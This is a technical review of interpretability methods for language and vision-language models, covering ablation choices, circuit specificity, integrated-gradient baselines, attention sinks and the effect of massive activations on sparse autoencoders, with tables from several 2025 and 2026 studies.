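For a more direct test, the researchers started with the connections that all five conditions shared and added those unique to one condition. If the added connections served rare words in particular, they should raise accuracy on rare words more than on common ones. The table gives this advantage in percentage points, calculated as the gain in accuracy on a condition's own prompts minus the average gain on the other prompts.

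| Model | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 2.3 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Pythia-160m | 2.2 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Pythia-410m | 1.6 | 6.8 | −0.1 |
| Pythia-1b | 2.8 | 6.9 | 0.0 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 2.3 | 4.8 | 0.1 |

The advantage was statistically significant in all five models under resampling (*p* ≤ 0.028) but in none under mean ablation (*p* ≥ 0.093), and it was close to zero under zero ablation. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the small advantage probably comes from resampling rather than real specialisation.

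The table supports this reading less well than they suggest. In the three largest models, the advantage was bigger under mean ablation than under resampling, both in points and relative to its spread, so the lack of significance is weak evidence that it had disappeared. Under zero ablation, those three models answered fewer than 1 prompt in 200 correctly, so there was hardly any accuracy in which an advantage could appear. The best evidence for their reading is Pythia-160m, which kept some of its accuracy under zero ablation and gained 12.7 points both on its own prompts and on the others.

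They are more careful about a second task, in which the model must choose between "is" and "are". Only Pythia-410m showed a significant advantage under resampling, of 1.9 points, and it fell to 0.2 under zero ablation. But a direct comparison found no significant difference between the two methods, and they point out that a result can be significant under one method and not the other without the methods disagreeing. The same caution applies to the copying task.

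Their larger claim is better supported. The connections unique to one condition helped the other conditions 81% to 97% as much as they helped their own under resampling, and 66% to 96% as much under mean ablation, so circuits that look different can evidently do the same job. The test could also detect real differences. When the researchers trained small models to follow two unrelated rules, one by copying from the prompt and one from memory, connections from one rule's circuit did not help with the other rule.

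These circuits also contained attention sinks, heads that attend mostly to the BOS token. Such heads were rare in the common core and unusually frequent among the connections unique to one condition. When the researchers cut all the connections from these heads, the circuits' accuracy fell from 89.9% to 22.4% in Pythia-160m and from 96.0% to 76.7% in Pythia-410m. The drops were similar for rare and common words. Cutting the same number of random connections reduced accuracy to below 4% in both models.

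These heads can't all have been idle. Cutting a connection replaces the head's output with its output on a matched prompt, so cutting off a head whose output is constant, whether near zero or large, should have had almost no effect. More likely, many of them divide their attention, with most of it on the BOS token and the rest responding to the text. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest instead that the heads suppress competing signals, but didn't test this.

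### Testing whether a circuit belongs to its task

A circuit can pass every usual test and still reveal little about its task if the model would need the same components for any other task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) investigated how often this happens. They used six tasks: two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, indirect object identification, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and the easy and hard parts of ARC, a set of school science questions. They tested Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each with its instruction-tuned version, and Qwen3 4B.

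For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored every component with two gradient-based methods, EAP-IG and RelP, and kept the top 10%. The task's circuit was the set of components kept in at least half of the examples. They did this once with whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks (234 to 1,188 per model) and once with the individual neurons inside the feed-forward blocks (229,376 to 350,208 per model).

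The circuits made of whole components were stable across examples. With EAP-IG, the task's circuit covered a median of 88.6% of a single example's circuit, compared with only 3.9% when the circuits were made of neurons.

Next they set each circuit to zero and measured accuracy on 200 fresh examples of every task. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the accuracy that task *A* loses when the researchers ablate task *B*'s circuit, the specificity gap for task *A* is

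$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B$$

Suppose removing the addition circuit lowers performance on addition by 60 points, and removing one of the other five circuits lowers it by an average of 58. The gap is 2 points, so calling the first set of components "the addition circuit" would be misleading. The table gives the average gaps, along with those from a second run that used mean ablation.

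| Circuit made of | Scoring method | Gap, zero ablation | Gap, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and feed-forward blocks | EAP-IG | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and feed-forward blocks | RelP | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons | RelP | 26.8 | 30.7 |

Removing circuits made of whole components damaged other tasks about as much as the circuits' own tasks. The 5.4-point gap for RelP comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, where the gap was about 13 points each. In the other three models, it was between −1.0 and 1.1 points.

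With EAP-IG, the circuits for two different tasks also shared an average of 56% of their combined components. The circuits that the two scoring methods found for the same task shared only 23%, so the choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did.

Part of this overlap is mathematically unavoidable. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, so its circuits can include about 23, and nearly all of those EAP-IG selects are feed-forward blocks. The model has only 26 such blocks, so any two sets of 22 must share at least 18. Zeroing that many blocks would probably ruin performance on any task, and if removing either of two circuits reduces accuracy to chance, the gap between them is zero whatever the components do. The Llama and Qwen circuits contain many more heads and their gaps are just as small, but they also include a large share of their models' feed-forward blocks.

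Li and Subramani ran a further test that partly meets this objection. They split each pair of circuits into shared components and components exclusive to one circuit, then ablated each part separately. For most tasks, ablating the components exclusive to a task's circuit damaged the other tasks at least as much as the task itself. The exception was addition, whose exclusive components accounted for 95% of its accuracy and about 25% of the accuracy on other tasks. Circuits at this level can therefore be specific when a task relies on components of its own.

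Circuits made of neurons were far more specific, but the few neurons that recur across examples account for only a very small part of what the model does on each one. They aren't always important either, since zeroing the neuron circuit for indirect object identification left accuracy on that task unchanged.

### General machinery or idle infrastructure

In reply to their own criticism, Li and Subramani suggest that circuits for different tasks should perhaps overlap, because training favours general operations, such as looking something up in the prompt, that a model can apply to new problems. If so, the common components are themselves a discovery.

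In Llama 3.2 3B, the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, consisting of 14 of the model's 28 feed-forward blocks and three attention heads. From the last token of the prompt, one of these heads, in layer 15, gave 34% of its attention to the digits in addition problems, 47% to the true and false values in logic problems, and 47% to the names in sentences about Mary and John. It seems to find the words that matter in quite different tasks, whatever it then does with them.

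Another of the three, in layer 4, is an attention sink, with 76.2% of its attention on the BOS token and 9.6% on the body of the prompt. The third, in layer 9, split its attention almost evenly between the two.

The sink head could be supplying a constant that later layers need, without doing any computation specific to the task. Or the small part of its attention that reaches the prompt could matter. Li and Subramani measured only attention weights, from one position on 16 prompts per task, and these can't distinguish the two possibilities. Their method of choosing circuits provides slight evidence against a pure constant, since both scoring methods start from the difference between a component's outputs on two matched prompts, and a head whose output never changed would score zero. Replacing this one head's output with its average, and then with zero, would be a quick way to find out.

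Their check with mean ablation addresses the same issue for whole circuits. Mean ablation did about as much damage as zero ablation, and the two sets of accuracy losses had a correlation of 0.97 for whole components. If the circuits had mattered only for their constants, mean ablation would have left the models mostly intact. The low specificity therefore isn't an artefact of zeroing. The circuits as a whole do something that varies with the input and that all six tasks need, which favours general machinery over idle infrastructure. But the check can't show that every component in a circuit does this. It switched roughly 20 to 100 components to their averages at once, depending on the model, so a few that supply only constants would go unnoticed.

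Li and Subramani's result also weakens the common inference that tasks with overlapping circuits rely on the same algorithm. The circuits for addition and school science overlap heavily, but it is implausible that a model solves both by the same method. Earlier researchers drew this inference after finding that 78% of the heads in GPT-2 Medium's circuit for indirect object identification also belong to its circuit for naming the colours of objects. Their conclusion may still be true of those two tasks.

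Researchers still publish circuits without a comparison of this kind, though it can be informative. In *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), Park, Jeong and Kang looked for attention heads that appear in a model's circuits only after training on step-by-step reasoning, then zeroed five to ten of them at a time. In a distilled DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters, zeroing these "reasoning heads" lowered the score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 30.0 to 26.6 percent, a loss of one problem out of 30. When they zeroed heads from a circuit for trivia questions, the model scored 0 on that competition and on all three other tests.

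Park and colleagues regard the smaller drop as evidence that the reasoning heads are responsible for the new ability. By that standard, the larger drop from zeroing the trivia heads would be much stronger evidence that those heads are responsible, but it is hard to believe that they specialise in mathematics. They could be general-purpose, or they could supply a constant that the model needs to avoid producing nonsense. Zeroing can't distinguish between these possibilities, and the researchers didn't try replacing the heads' outputs with their averages. The pattern also didn't hold in the 7-billion-parameter version, where zeroing any of the three groups of heads they tried raised the 2024 AIME score from 40.0 to at least 50.0.

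### Two opposite errors

Zero ablation can lead a researcher to mistake idle infrastructure for part of the algorithm. If a component supplies a constant that the task needs, like the component that always outputs 10, zeroing it makes the task fail, and the researcher adds it to the circuit. Repeating the test with each component's average output in place of zero exposes the error, provided that the researcher tests components one at a time or in small groups and takes the averages over a broader set of inputs than the task's own.

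The opposite error is to dismiss a head because nothing in the test set activated it. Choosing a better replacement doesn't prevent this error. If a head outputs zero on every test input, replacing that output with zero, its average over those inputs, or its value on another test input changes nothing, and no other constant would be a better choice. Researchers who count inactive heads on a single benchmark risk making the same error.

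Researchers can easily underestimate how many inputs a test needs. In a sample of 200 inputs, a head that is active on one input in ten will almost certainly be active at least once, but a head that is active on one in a thousand has an 82% chance of being inactive on all 200.

The usual way of building a circuit adds to the problem. Li and Subramani kept only the components that ranked highly in at least half of a task's examples, which excluded any head that was indispensable for only a tenth of them. When they repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B with features from sparse autoencoders, 256 features met this rule for indirect object identification, and zeroing them all left accuracy at 100%. When they instead zeroed each sentence's own top tenth of features, the probability of the right name fell by a factor of more than 100,000. They conclude that the features common to most sentences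 represent the sentence template, while the ones that pick out the name differ from sentence to sentence.

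## Attribution scores and the reference point they assume

Ablation takes at least one extra run of the model for every component, which is slow when there are hundreds of thousands of neurons to test. Attribution scores are faster to compute, because a single backward pass through the network gives the gradients for every component and every input token. But as with ablation, the researcher has to choose a baseline. To claim that a word added 2 points to an output, a researcher has to compare that output with what the model would have produced if the word had been missing or different. Some methods make this baseline explicit, while others implicitly set it to zero.

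### Integrated gradients

A gradient alone is a poor attribution score because it measures only the slope at the current input. Suppose an output rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, so *x* gets a score of zero, even though setting *x* to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, avoided this problem by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$. Their method, integrated gradients, gives feature *i* the score

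$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

where *F* is the network's output. The integral is the average slope along the path, and the bracket in front is the distance that the feature moves. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for half of the path and 0 for the rest. The average is 0.5, the distance is 2 and the score is 1.

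By the chain rule, the terms for all the features add up to the rate at which the output changes along the path. Their integrals therefore add up to the total change:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i = \int_0^1 \frac{d}{d\alpha}F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha = F(x) - F(x')$$

These attribution scores divide up the difference between the network's output on the input and its output on a baseline, so changing the baseline can change the scores. Take a network that computes $F = x_2(x_1+1)$, with the input (3, 10) and an output of 40. Along the straight line from a baseline of (0, 0) to the input, the slope for $x_1$ averages 5 and the slope for $x_2$ averages 2.5, so the scores are 3 × 5 = 15 for $x_1$ and 10 × 2.5 = 25 for $x_2$. A different baseline can change which input scores higher.

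| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 15 | 25 |
| (1, 9) | 18 | 19 | 3 |
| (−1, 10) | 0 | 40 | 0 |

If (1, 9) is the average input, $x_2$ is close to its usual value and explains little of what is unusual about this output. With zero as the reference point instead, $x_2$ is the more important feature.

Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline whose output is near zero, so that the scores add up to approximately the output being explained. Baselines that meet this condition can still rank the features differently. For example, (0, 0) and (−1, 10) both give an output of 0 but rank the two features in opposite orders. Sundararajan and colleagues also want the baseline to contain no signal, which is harder to achieve.

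### What counts as a missing input

A black picture was the suggested baseline for images. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) shows the drawback with a photograph of a killer whale, where the black parts of the animal got no credit. The attribution formula multiplies by each pixel's distance from the baseline, which is zero for a pixel that was already black. The article also describes a medical model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. With an all-zero baseline, a blood sugar level of 0 would get a score of 0, although it would be fatal.

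The article also compares other baselines, each with its own bias. Using a blurred copy of the picture favours pixels that differ from their neighbours, and the picture that differs most from the original still contains a lot of information about it. Averaging the scores over many random baselines makes them depend less on any one baseline, but the researcher must still choose which distribution to draw the baselines from.

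Text has no obvious equivalent of a black picture. Sundararajan and colleagues replaced each word's embedding (the vector that represents the word on entry to the network) with an all-zero vector. They conceded that this isn't a valid input, but argued that it works because training tends to give unimportant words short vectors. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports that it works poorly in large language models, because part of the path from zero runs through inputs unlike anything in training, which distorts the scores.

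*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses a diffusion language model, which avoids this difficulty. The model learns by filling in masked words, so it has learned to treat the mask token as missing information. Models that write from left to right have no such token. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also masks the whole prompt but keeps the text generated so far, so the scores add up to the effect of inserting the prompt.

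For reasoning models, *DeltaTrace* (2026) replaces prompt tokens with the end-of-sequence token and keeps the model's response fixed. This is a real token, but a prompt full of end markers is still unusual text. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025), which compares attribution scores with brain recordings, uses the Captum library's default setting for integrated gradients.

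The baseline also determines whether an attention sink can receive a nonzero score. In a translation model, Sundararajan and colleagues set every embedding to zero except the start and end markers. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) likewise keeps RoBERTa's special tokens so that their scores stay at zero. A marker that is the same in the input and the baseline gets a score of zero, even if the model would fail without it. Keeping the markers makes sense for a researcher who wants to know what the words contributed. If the baseline replaces the BOS token too, the scores include the effect of removing a sink.

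### Scores with a hidden baseline of zero

To trace circuits, researchers often use a simpler score, a component's activation *a* multiplied by the gradient:

$$\text{score} = a\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial a} \;\approx\; F(a) - F(0)$$

The formula implicitly uses a baseline of zero, as the approximation on the right shows. If the output were linear in the activation, the score would equal the effect of setting the activation to zero. For a different baseline $a'$, the first factor would be $a - a'$.

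Suppose one component always outputs 100, and the slope of the model's output with respect to it is 0.02. Another component usually outputs 0 but outputs 3 on this input, and its slope is 0.5. Multiplying each component's output by its slope gives scores of 2 and 1.5, so the constant component ranks first. If we instead measure each component's output from its average, the scores are 0 and about 1.5. As with zero ablation, the score of 2 estimates how removing the constant would affect the model's output, but doesn't explain why the model responded to this input as it did.

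A huge activation can get a tiny score, because normalisation can flatten the gradient. Suppose a model rescales the vector (100, 1) to length 1 before using its first entry. That entry becomes almost exactly 1, and doubling the 100 would barely change it. The gradient is tiny and the score is about 0.0001, even though setting the 100 to zero would change the result from 1 to 0. Many circuit methods instead freeze the normalisation, treating the vector's length as a fixed number. The gradient is then about 1/100 and the score is about 1. The same activation can therefore look irrelevant or all-important depending on whether the normalisation is frozen.

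Researchers have a good reason to hold the length fixed when they score the entries of a normalised vector. With ordinary gradients, the scores of all the entries add up to zero, so they can't divide up the output as they can when the length is fixed.

### The BOS token in ADAG

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) directly encountered the zero baseline's effect on a sink in *ADAG*, an automated system that traces circuits of feed-forward neurons, groups neurons with similar roles and has language models describe each group. ADAG represents a neuron partly by its input attributions, which are activation-times-gradient scores for every token in the text. To make the scores add up, it treats non-linear steps such as softmax as fixed multipliers.

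The researchers sampled 128 neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and scored the texts that activated them most. In the later layers, most of the input attribution went to the BOS token. They suspect this is related to attention sinks, and exclude the token from the input attributions in all their experiments.

The connection is plausible because strong sinks are common in this family of models. Even if each head takes only a small vector from the BOS token, these vectors can add up over many heads and layers, and a zero baseline attributes the whole sum to the token. The token's value vectors are constant, so the sum can vary only with how much heads attend to it.

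Leaving out the BOS token makes neurons easier to compare. ADAG groups neurons partly by the cosine similarity of their input attributions. Suppose one neuron has scores of 9 for the BOS token, 3 for "Dallas" and 0 for "capital", and another has 9, 0 and 3. Their similarity is 0.9 with the BOS token and 0 without it. If included, the token would also be near the top of most neuron descriptions, where it wouldn't help explain what a neuron responds to.

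The groups that ADAG finds this way seem to affect the model's answers. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Zeroing a group labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. On a prompt designed to elicit dangerous medical advice, zeroing a group of 13 neurons labelled "pills safety redirect" raised the share of harmful answers from 28% to 88%.

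But excluding the BOS token also hides how much of a neuron's activation the words explain. A neuron with scores of 9, 3 and 0 then looks the same as one with 0, 3 and 0, although "Dallas" accounts for a quarter of the total in the first neuron and all of it in the second. Percentages are easy to misread for the same reason. Arora and colleagues report that the eight preceding tokens explain neurons well only in the first three layers, but they measure this as a share of the attribution left after removing the BOS token. If that token receives 60% of the attribution and the nearby words receive half of the rest, the nearby words account for 20% of the total.

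Excluding the BOS token also discards any variation in its score, which could show that heads had idled or become active. Subtracting the token's average score over many texts, or at least reporting its share separately, would be more informative. Excluding one token by name also wouldn't be enough in models with additional sinks, such as OLMo 2.

### What fixed attention patterns leave out

ADAG's scores have another limitation, which they share with Anthropic's attribution graphs. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) draw a graph for a single prompt. Its nodes are mainly input tokens, active features and possible outputs, and each connection has an attribution score. The researchers hold every attention weight at its value on that prompt so that the scores add up exactly.

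This turns attention into a fixed set of routes. The graph shows what information moved along them but not why the heads attended where they did. In one example, a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after another "Aunt", and Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the answer but doesn't show that heads attended to it because it had followed "Aunt" before. Ameisen and colleagues say that in many cases this omission makes their graphs "essentially useless".

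The omission matters particularly for heads that switch on and off. Suppose a head would add 10 to some feature if it put no attention on its sink. With 0.95 of its attention on the sink, it adds 0.5. A trigger word elsewhere in the sentence reduces the sink's share to 0.05, and the head adds 9.5. The trigger word causes an increase of 9, but attribution with fixed attention weights credits all 9.5 to the tokens whose value vectors the head moved, and none to the trigger word unless it is one of those tokens.

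On a text without the trigger, the head has only a weak connection in the graph, and researchers usually prune weak connections to keep the graph readable. After pruning, they can't distinguish a head that is inactive only because the trigger is absent from one that has nothing to do with the task.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill part of this gap. If a sparse autoencoder has split the vectors at the attending and attended tokens into features, the attention score splits into a term for every pair:

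$$s_{ij} = \sum_a \sum_b f_a\, g_b\; u_a^{\top} W_{QK}\, u_b \;+\; \text{bias and error terms}$$

Here $f_a$ and $g_b$ are the strengths of features *a* and *b* at the attending token *i* and the attended token *j*, $u_a$ and $u_b$ are their directions, and $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to each connection in the graph, to know which heads to examine.

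In the Aunt Sally example, heads attended to "Sally" partly because that token had features for the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers removed these features from the attention calculation in the relevant heads, the model stopped answering "Sally" and gave generic aunt names instead.

Another case comes closer to explaining why a head becomes active. When asked whether a banana is yellow, the model uses one set of heads that attend to "banana" when the stated colour is right and another set that attend to it when the colour is wrong. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one when calculating these heads' queries moved attention to "banana" from the first set to the second and changed the answer from yes to no.

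Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that explaining a score is not the same as explaining the attention weight, because tokens compete for attention. With softmax, the ratio of two weights depends on the difference between their scores:

$$\log\frac{\alpha_{ij}}{\alpha_{is}} = s_{ij} - s_{is}$$

If "banana" scores 2 and the sink *s* scores 5, "banana" gets about a twentieth of the sink's attention. To explain why the head is idle, a researcher needs to break down the difference of −3 rather than the 2 alone, which makes the sink's score the natural baseline. The method provides the scores at every position, but researchers still have to look for competition from the sink by hand. It also explains one prompt at a time, so it can't show how often a head is idle. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) has since introduced an interactive tool for investigating heads, modelled on displays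 of how features activate across a wide range of data.

### Attention maps as explanations

Attention weights themselves are also popular as explanations, especially in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. An attention map shows how much weight the model gives each part of the image when processing the words of the question. Researchers often treat the map as a record of where the model looked, and some methods use it to crop an image or discard parts of it.

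Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, studied ten vision-language models from four families. They counted an image token as a visual sink if it lay outside the object in question and got at least 100 times the attention it would get from an even spread. In seven of the models, a few of these tokens took between a quarter and four fifths of the attention on the image. The sinks hardly depended on the question, since replacing it with a generic prompt left most of them in place.

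The keys of these tokens point in nearly the same direction as the key of the model's text sink, which is usually the first token. In the four models where the researchers tested this, copying the text sink's key to eight random image tokens gave those tokens 91% to 97% of the attention on the image.

The researchers removed the sinks by moving this component of the sinks' keys to the median for the image, without changing any queries or value vectors. In the same four models, the attention returned to the text sink, whose share rose by 10 to 21 percentage points, while attention on the object stayed about the same. Accuracy changed by at most three points. The table includes these four models and the three Gemma 4 models.

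| Model | Sinks' share of attention on the image | Length of sinks' contribution relative to the head's output | Answers unchanged by the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 70% | 0.11 | 99% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 75% | 0.13 | 98% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 29% | 0.03 | 94% |
| Pixtral 12B | 77% | 0.16 | 97% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 62% | 1.20 | 85% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 65% | 1.00 | 96% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 80% | 1.07 | 78% |

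In the Qwen, InternVL and Pixtral models, the sinks have very short value vectors, so they contribute little despite the attention they receive. In Gemma 4, most layers attend only to a window of recent tokens, and the question comes too late in the sequence to reach the text sink. Image tokens become the sinks instead, but their value vectors are of ordinary length, and they dominate the heads' output. The title's "not seen" therefore applies to only four of the seven models with strong visual sinks. The last column is a weak test for Gemma 4 because the edit changed some answers without removing the sinks from the map, so the sizes of the contributions are better evidence.

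Removing the sinks made the map a much better guide to the image. In the four models where the edit worked, the most-attended image token was never on the object in question before the edit and was on it in 16% to 72% of images afterwards. Zhang and colleagues then gave the models a crop of the most-attended region whenever their output became uncertain. In Qwen3-VL 8B, the crop missed the object 78% of the time with the original map and 10% with the cleaned one. Averaged over seven models and four benchmarks, adding the crop raised accuracy by 2.9 points with the original map and 4.1 with the cleaned one.

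Deleting the most-attended tokens from the map is simpler than the edit but less reliable. In Qwen3-VL 8B, averaged over the upper half of the layers, the top token was on the object in 20% of images after deletion and 45% after the edit. InternVL3 8B has almost no visual sinks, and 85% of the tokens above the threshold were on the object, so deleting them removed the signal the map was supposed to show.

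Zhang and colleagues conclude that the cleaned map again shows where the model attends. This goes too far, because the edit raised the object's rank without increasing the attention it received. The map also still leaves out the value vectors. When the researchers instead redirected the sinks' attention to the rest of the image, attention on the object rose by up to 2.6 times in Qwen3-VL 8B, but accuracy stayed flat.

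A misleading attention map doesn't harm every method that uses it. The researchers had Qwen3-VL 8B discard half or three quarters of the image tokens from layer 20 onwards, keeping those that received the most attention. Its accuracy was 73% whether they ranked the tokens by the original map or the cleaned one.

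## Feature dictionaries dominated by constant activity

Researchers often build circuits and attribution graphs from features rather than from heads or neurons, and the dictionary that supplies the features limits how good the result can be. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its dictionary by reconstructing a model's activations. If some activations are massive, reconstructing them can become most of the SAE's task, regardless of what else the model represents.

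### How researchers train and judge a sparse autoencoder

An SAE takes a vector *x*, usually from the residual stream after a particular layer, and computes

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first step gives each of several thousand features a score, and the function σ sets most of the scores to zero. The second step rebuilds the vector by multiplying each remaining feature's direction by its score and adding the results to a constant. Training reduces the squared error $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2$ while keeping few features active. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a collection of more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, limits the number of active features by adding a penalty for each one. A TopK SAE keeps the *k* highest scores, for example 64, and sets the rest to zero.

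Nobody knows the right features in advance, so researchers judge an SAE indirectly. One common measure is variance explained, which compares the SAE's squared error with the squared error from always guessing the average vector. If the SAE's error is 4% as large, it explains 96% of the variance.

Researchers also rank individual features by ablation, zeroing one feature at a time in the reconstruction and recording how much worse the model's predictions get. They often use this ranking to decide which features to study.

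### One direction with most of the variance

If each token's vector is plotted as a point, the first principal component is the direction in which the points are most spread out. If the points form a cigar shape, it runs along the cigar's length. A few very distant points can also determine this direction.

Suppose the vectors have 1,000 dimensions, and the first dimension is 1,000 for one token in a hundred and 0 for the rest. The variance in that dimension is 0.01 × 0.99 × 1,000² = 9,900. If each of the other 999 dimensions has a variance of 1, the first dimension accounts for 91% of the total variance.

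Massive activations barely change from text to text, but they dominate the variance because it is computed across tokens and they occur at only a few of them. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that the first principal component held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models.

They also tested how much of this component is constant. In Llama 3.1 8B, replacing the component with its overall average at every token raised the prediction loss from 2.60 to 4.61, but replacing it with its average for each position left the loss at 2.60. The component therefore matters, but the model needs only a fixed value for each position. GPT-2 behaved almost the same way. In Qwen2.5 7B, the loss rose from 2.58 to 8.44 with the overall average and to 4.44 with the average for each position, so position alone doesn't determine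 the component in that model.

### Why the most important features don't recur

Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs on the same activations several times, changing only the random seed. They counted a feature as recurring if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of a feature from another run. One would expect the features that matter most to the model to recur most reliably.

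In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features did not recur in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. Across the five worst-affected models, the average for the top 50 ranged from 43.5 to 48. In the two Gemma 2 models, it was only about 4 to 7.

This happens because an SAE can rebuild one large component in many equally good ways. Suppose the component is (120, 0). One run might learn the feature (1, 0) and give it a score of 120. Another might learn (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) and give each a score of 100, so that the second entries cancel. With more dimensions, a third run could use a different dimension for the part that cancels. All these solutions are exact and use few features, so TopK training does not favor any one of them.

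Delisle and Tan call the partly aligned features "tiles". Each model had 38 to 106 of them, about 1% of the features in use, and at most 2.6% recurred.

The same arithmetic explains why tiles rank so high. Removing (0.6, −0.8) from the example changes the reconstruction to (60, 80), which halves the large component and makes the other one 80 instead of 0. When Delisle and Tan removed only the part of a feature that lies outside the main direction, they still got at least 71% of the damage in every model they tested, and nearly all of it in GPT-2. The ranking therefore mostly reflects how the SAE happened to split up a constant.

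The training rule is part of the cause. In the example, the scores total 120 with the single feature and 200 with the pair, so a penalty on the total would favour the single feature. Adding a small penalty of this kind in GPT-2 raised the share of top-50 features that recurred from 6.4% to 94.9% and hardly changed the reconstruction error. An older type of SAE that uses such a penalty instead of TopK reached at least 95% in all eight models tested. But features that recur aren't necessarily informative. In GPT-2, 73% of the top 50 were still partly aligned with the dominant direction after the penalty was added.

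### Correcting the variance score

The dominant direction also inflates variance explained. Let *w* be its share of the variance, and let $U_1$ and $U_{\text{rest}}$ be the unexplained shares of the variance along it and outside it. Squared errors in perpendicular directions add up, so the total unexplained share is

$$U = w\,U_1 + (1-w)\,U_{\text{rest}}$$

SAEs reproduce the dominant direction almost perfectly. In the models that Delisle and Tan measured, it accounted for less than 0.3% of the total error. Setting $U_1$ to zero gives

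$$U_{\text{rest}} \approx \frac{U}{1-w}$$

For GPT-2, *w* is about 0.97, so the correction factor is 1/0.03, or about 33. If 0.4% is reported as unexplained, then about 13% is unexplained everywhere else. The formula matches the more exact measurements in the table to within 0.2%.

| Model | Share of variance in the dominant direction | Reported as unexplained | Unexplained outside that direction |
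|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.85% | 0.44% | 14.1% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.21% | 0.86% | 22.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.74% | 0.83% | 25.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.89% | 0.04% | 33.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 77.58% | 4.67% | 20.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.29% | 6.67% | 21.7% |

The SAE for Qwen2.5 7B has the best reported score in the table and the one for Gemma 2 9B has the worst, but the Qwen SAE performs worst outside the dominant direction.

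The correction is sensitive to rounding when *w* is close to 1. Rounding Qwen's share to 99.9% would give a factor of 1,000 instead of about 890. The correction also overstates the remaining error if the SAE reproduces the dominant direction badly, because the formula then counts that error as part of the error in the other directions.

A high score is hard to interpret unless the researchers also report *w*. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a score of 0.9978 for variance explained, its main measure of reconstruction. If one direction held 97% of the variance in that model, about 7% of the rest would be unexplained. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains on the raw vectors of all tokens at layer 3 of Pythia-70M. Delisle and Tan found a share of 82% at that layer in a nearly identical model. With that share, the unexplained fraction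 of the remaining variance would be about 5.5 times the overall unexplained fraction.

### Setting the direction aside

Delisle and Tan propose to keep the dominant direction out of the SAE. They subtract the average vector from every activation, find the first principal component, remove each vector's part along it, and train the SAE on what is left. When they insert the reconstruction into the model, they add the removed part and the average back, so the model still gets the large values it depends on.

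They also offer a repair for existing SAEs that takes less compute. It leaves the dictionary unchanged and removes from the importance ranking any feature whose squared cosine similarity with the dominant direction is 0.01 or more, which is 0.7% to 3.9% of the features in use. The table gives the share of the top 50 features that recurred in another run, and how much the full repair reduced the error outside the dominant direction.

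| Model | Standard SAE | Filtered ranking | Direction set aside | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.5% | 77.5% | 73.0% | 2.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 6.0% | 90.0% | 92.0% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.5% | 90.5% | 94.5% | 4.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.0% | 95.0% | 99.5% | 33.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 87.0% | 96.0% | 93.5% | 1.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 92.0% | 92.0% | 94.5% | 0.8% |

Filtering works about as well as retraining for choosing features that recur, but only retraining improves the reconstruction. The improvement is large only in Qwen2.5 7B. Replacing a model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction harms its predictions, and retraining reduced that harm by 44% in Qwen2.5 7B and by 0.6% to 10.6% in the other models.

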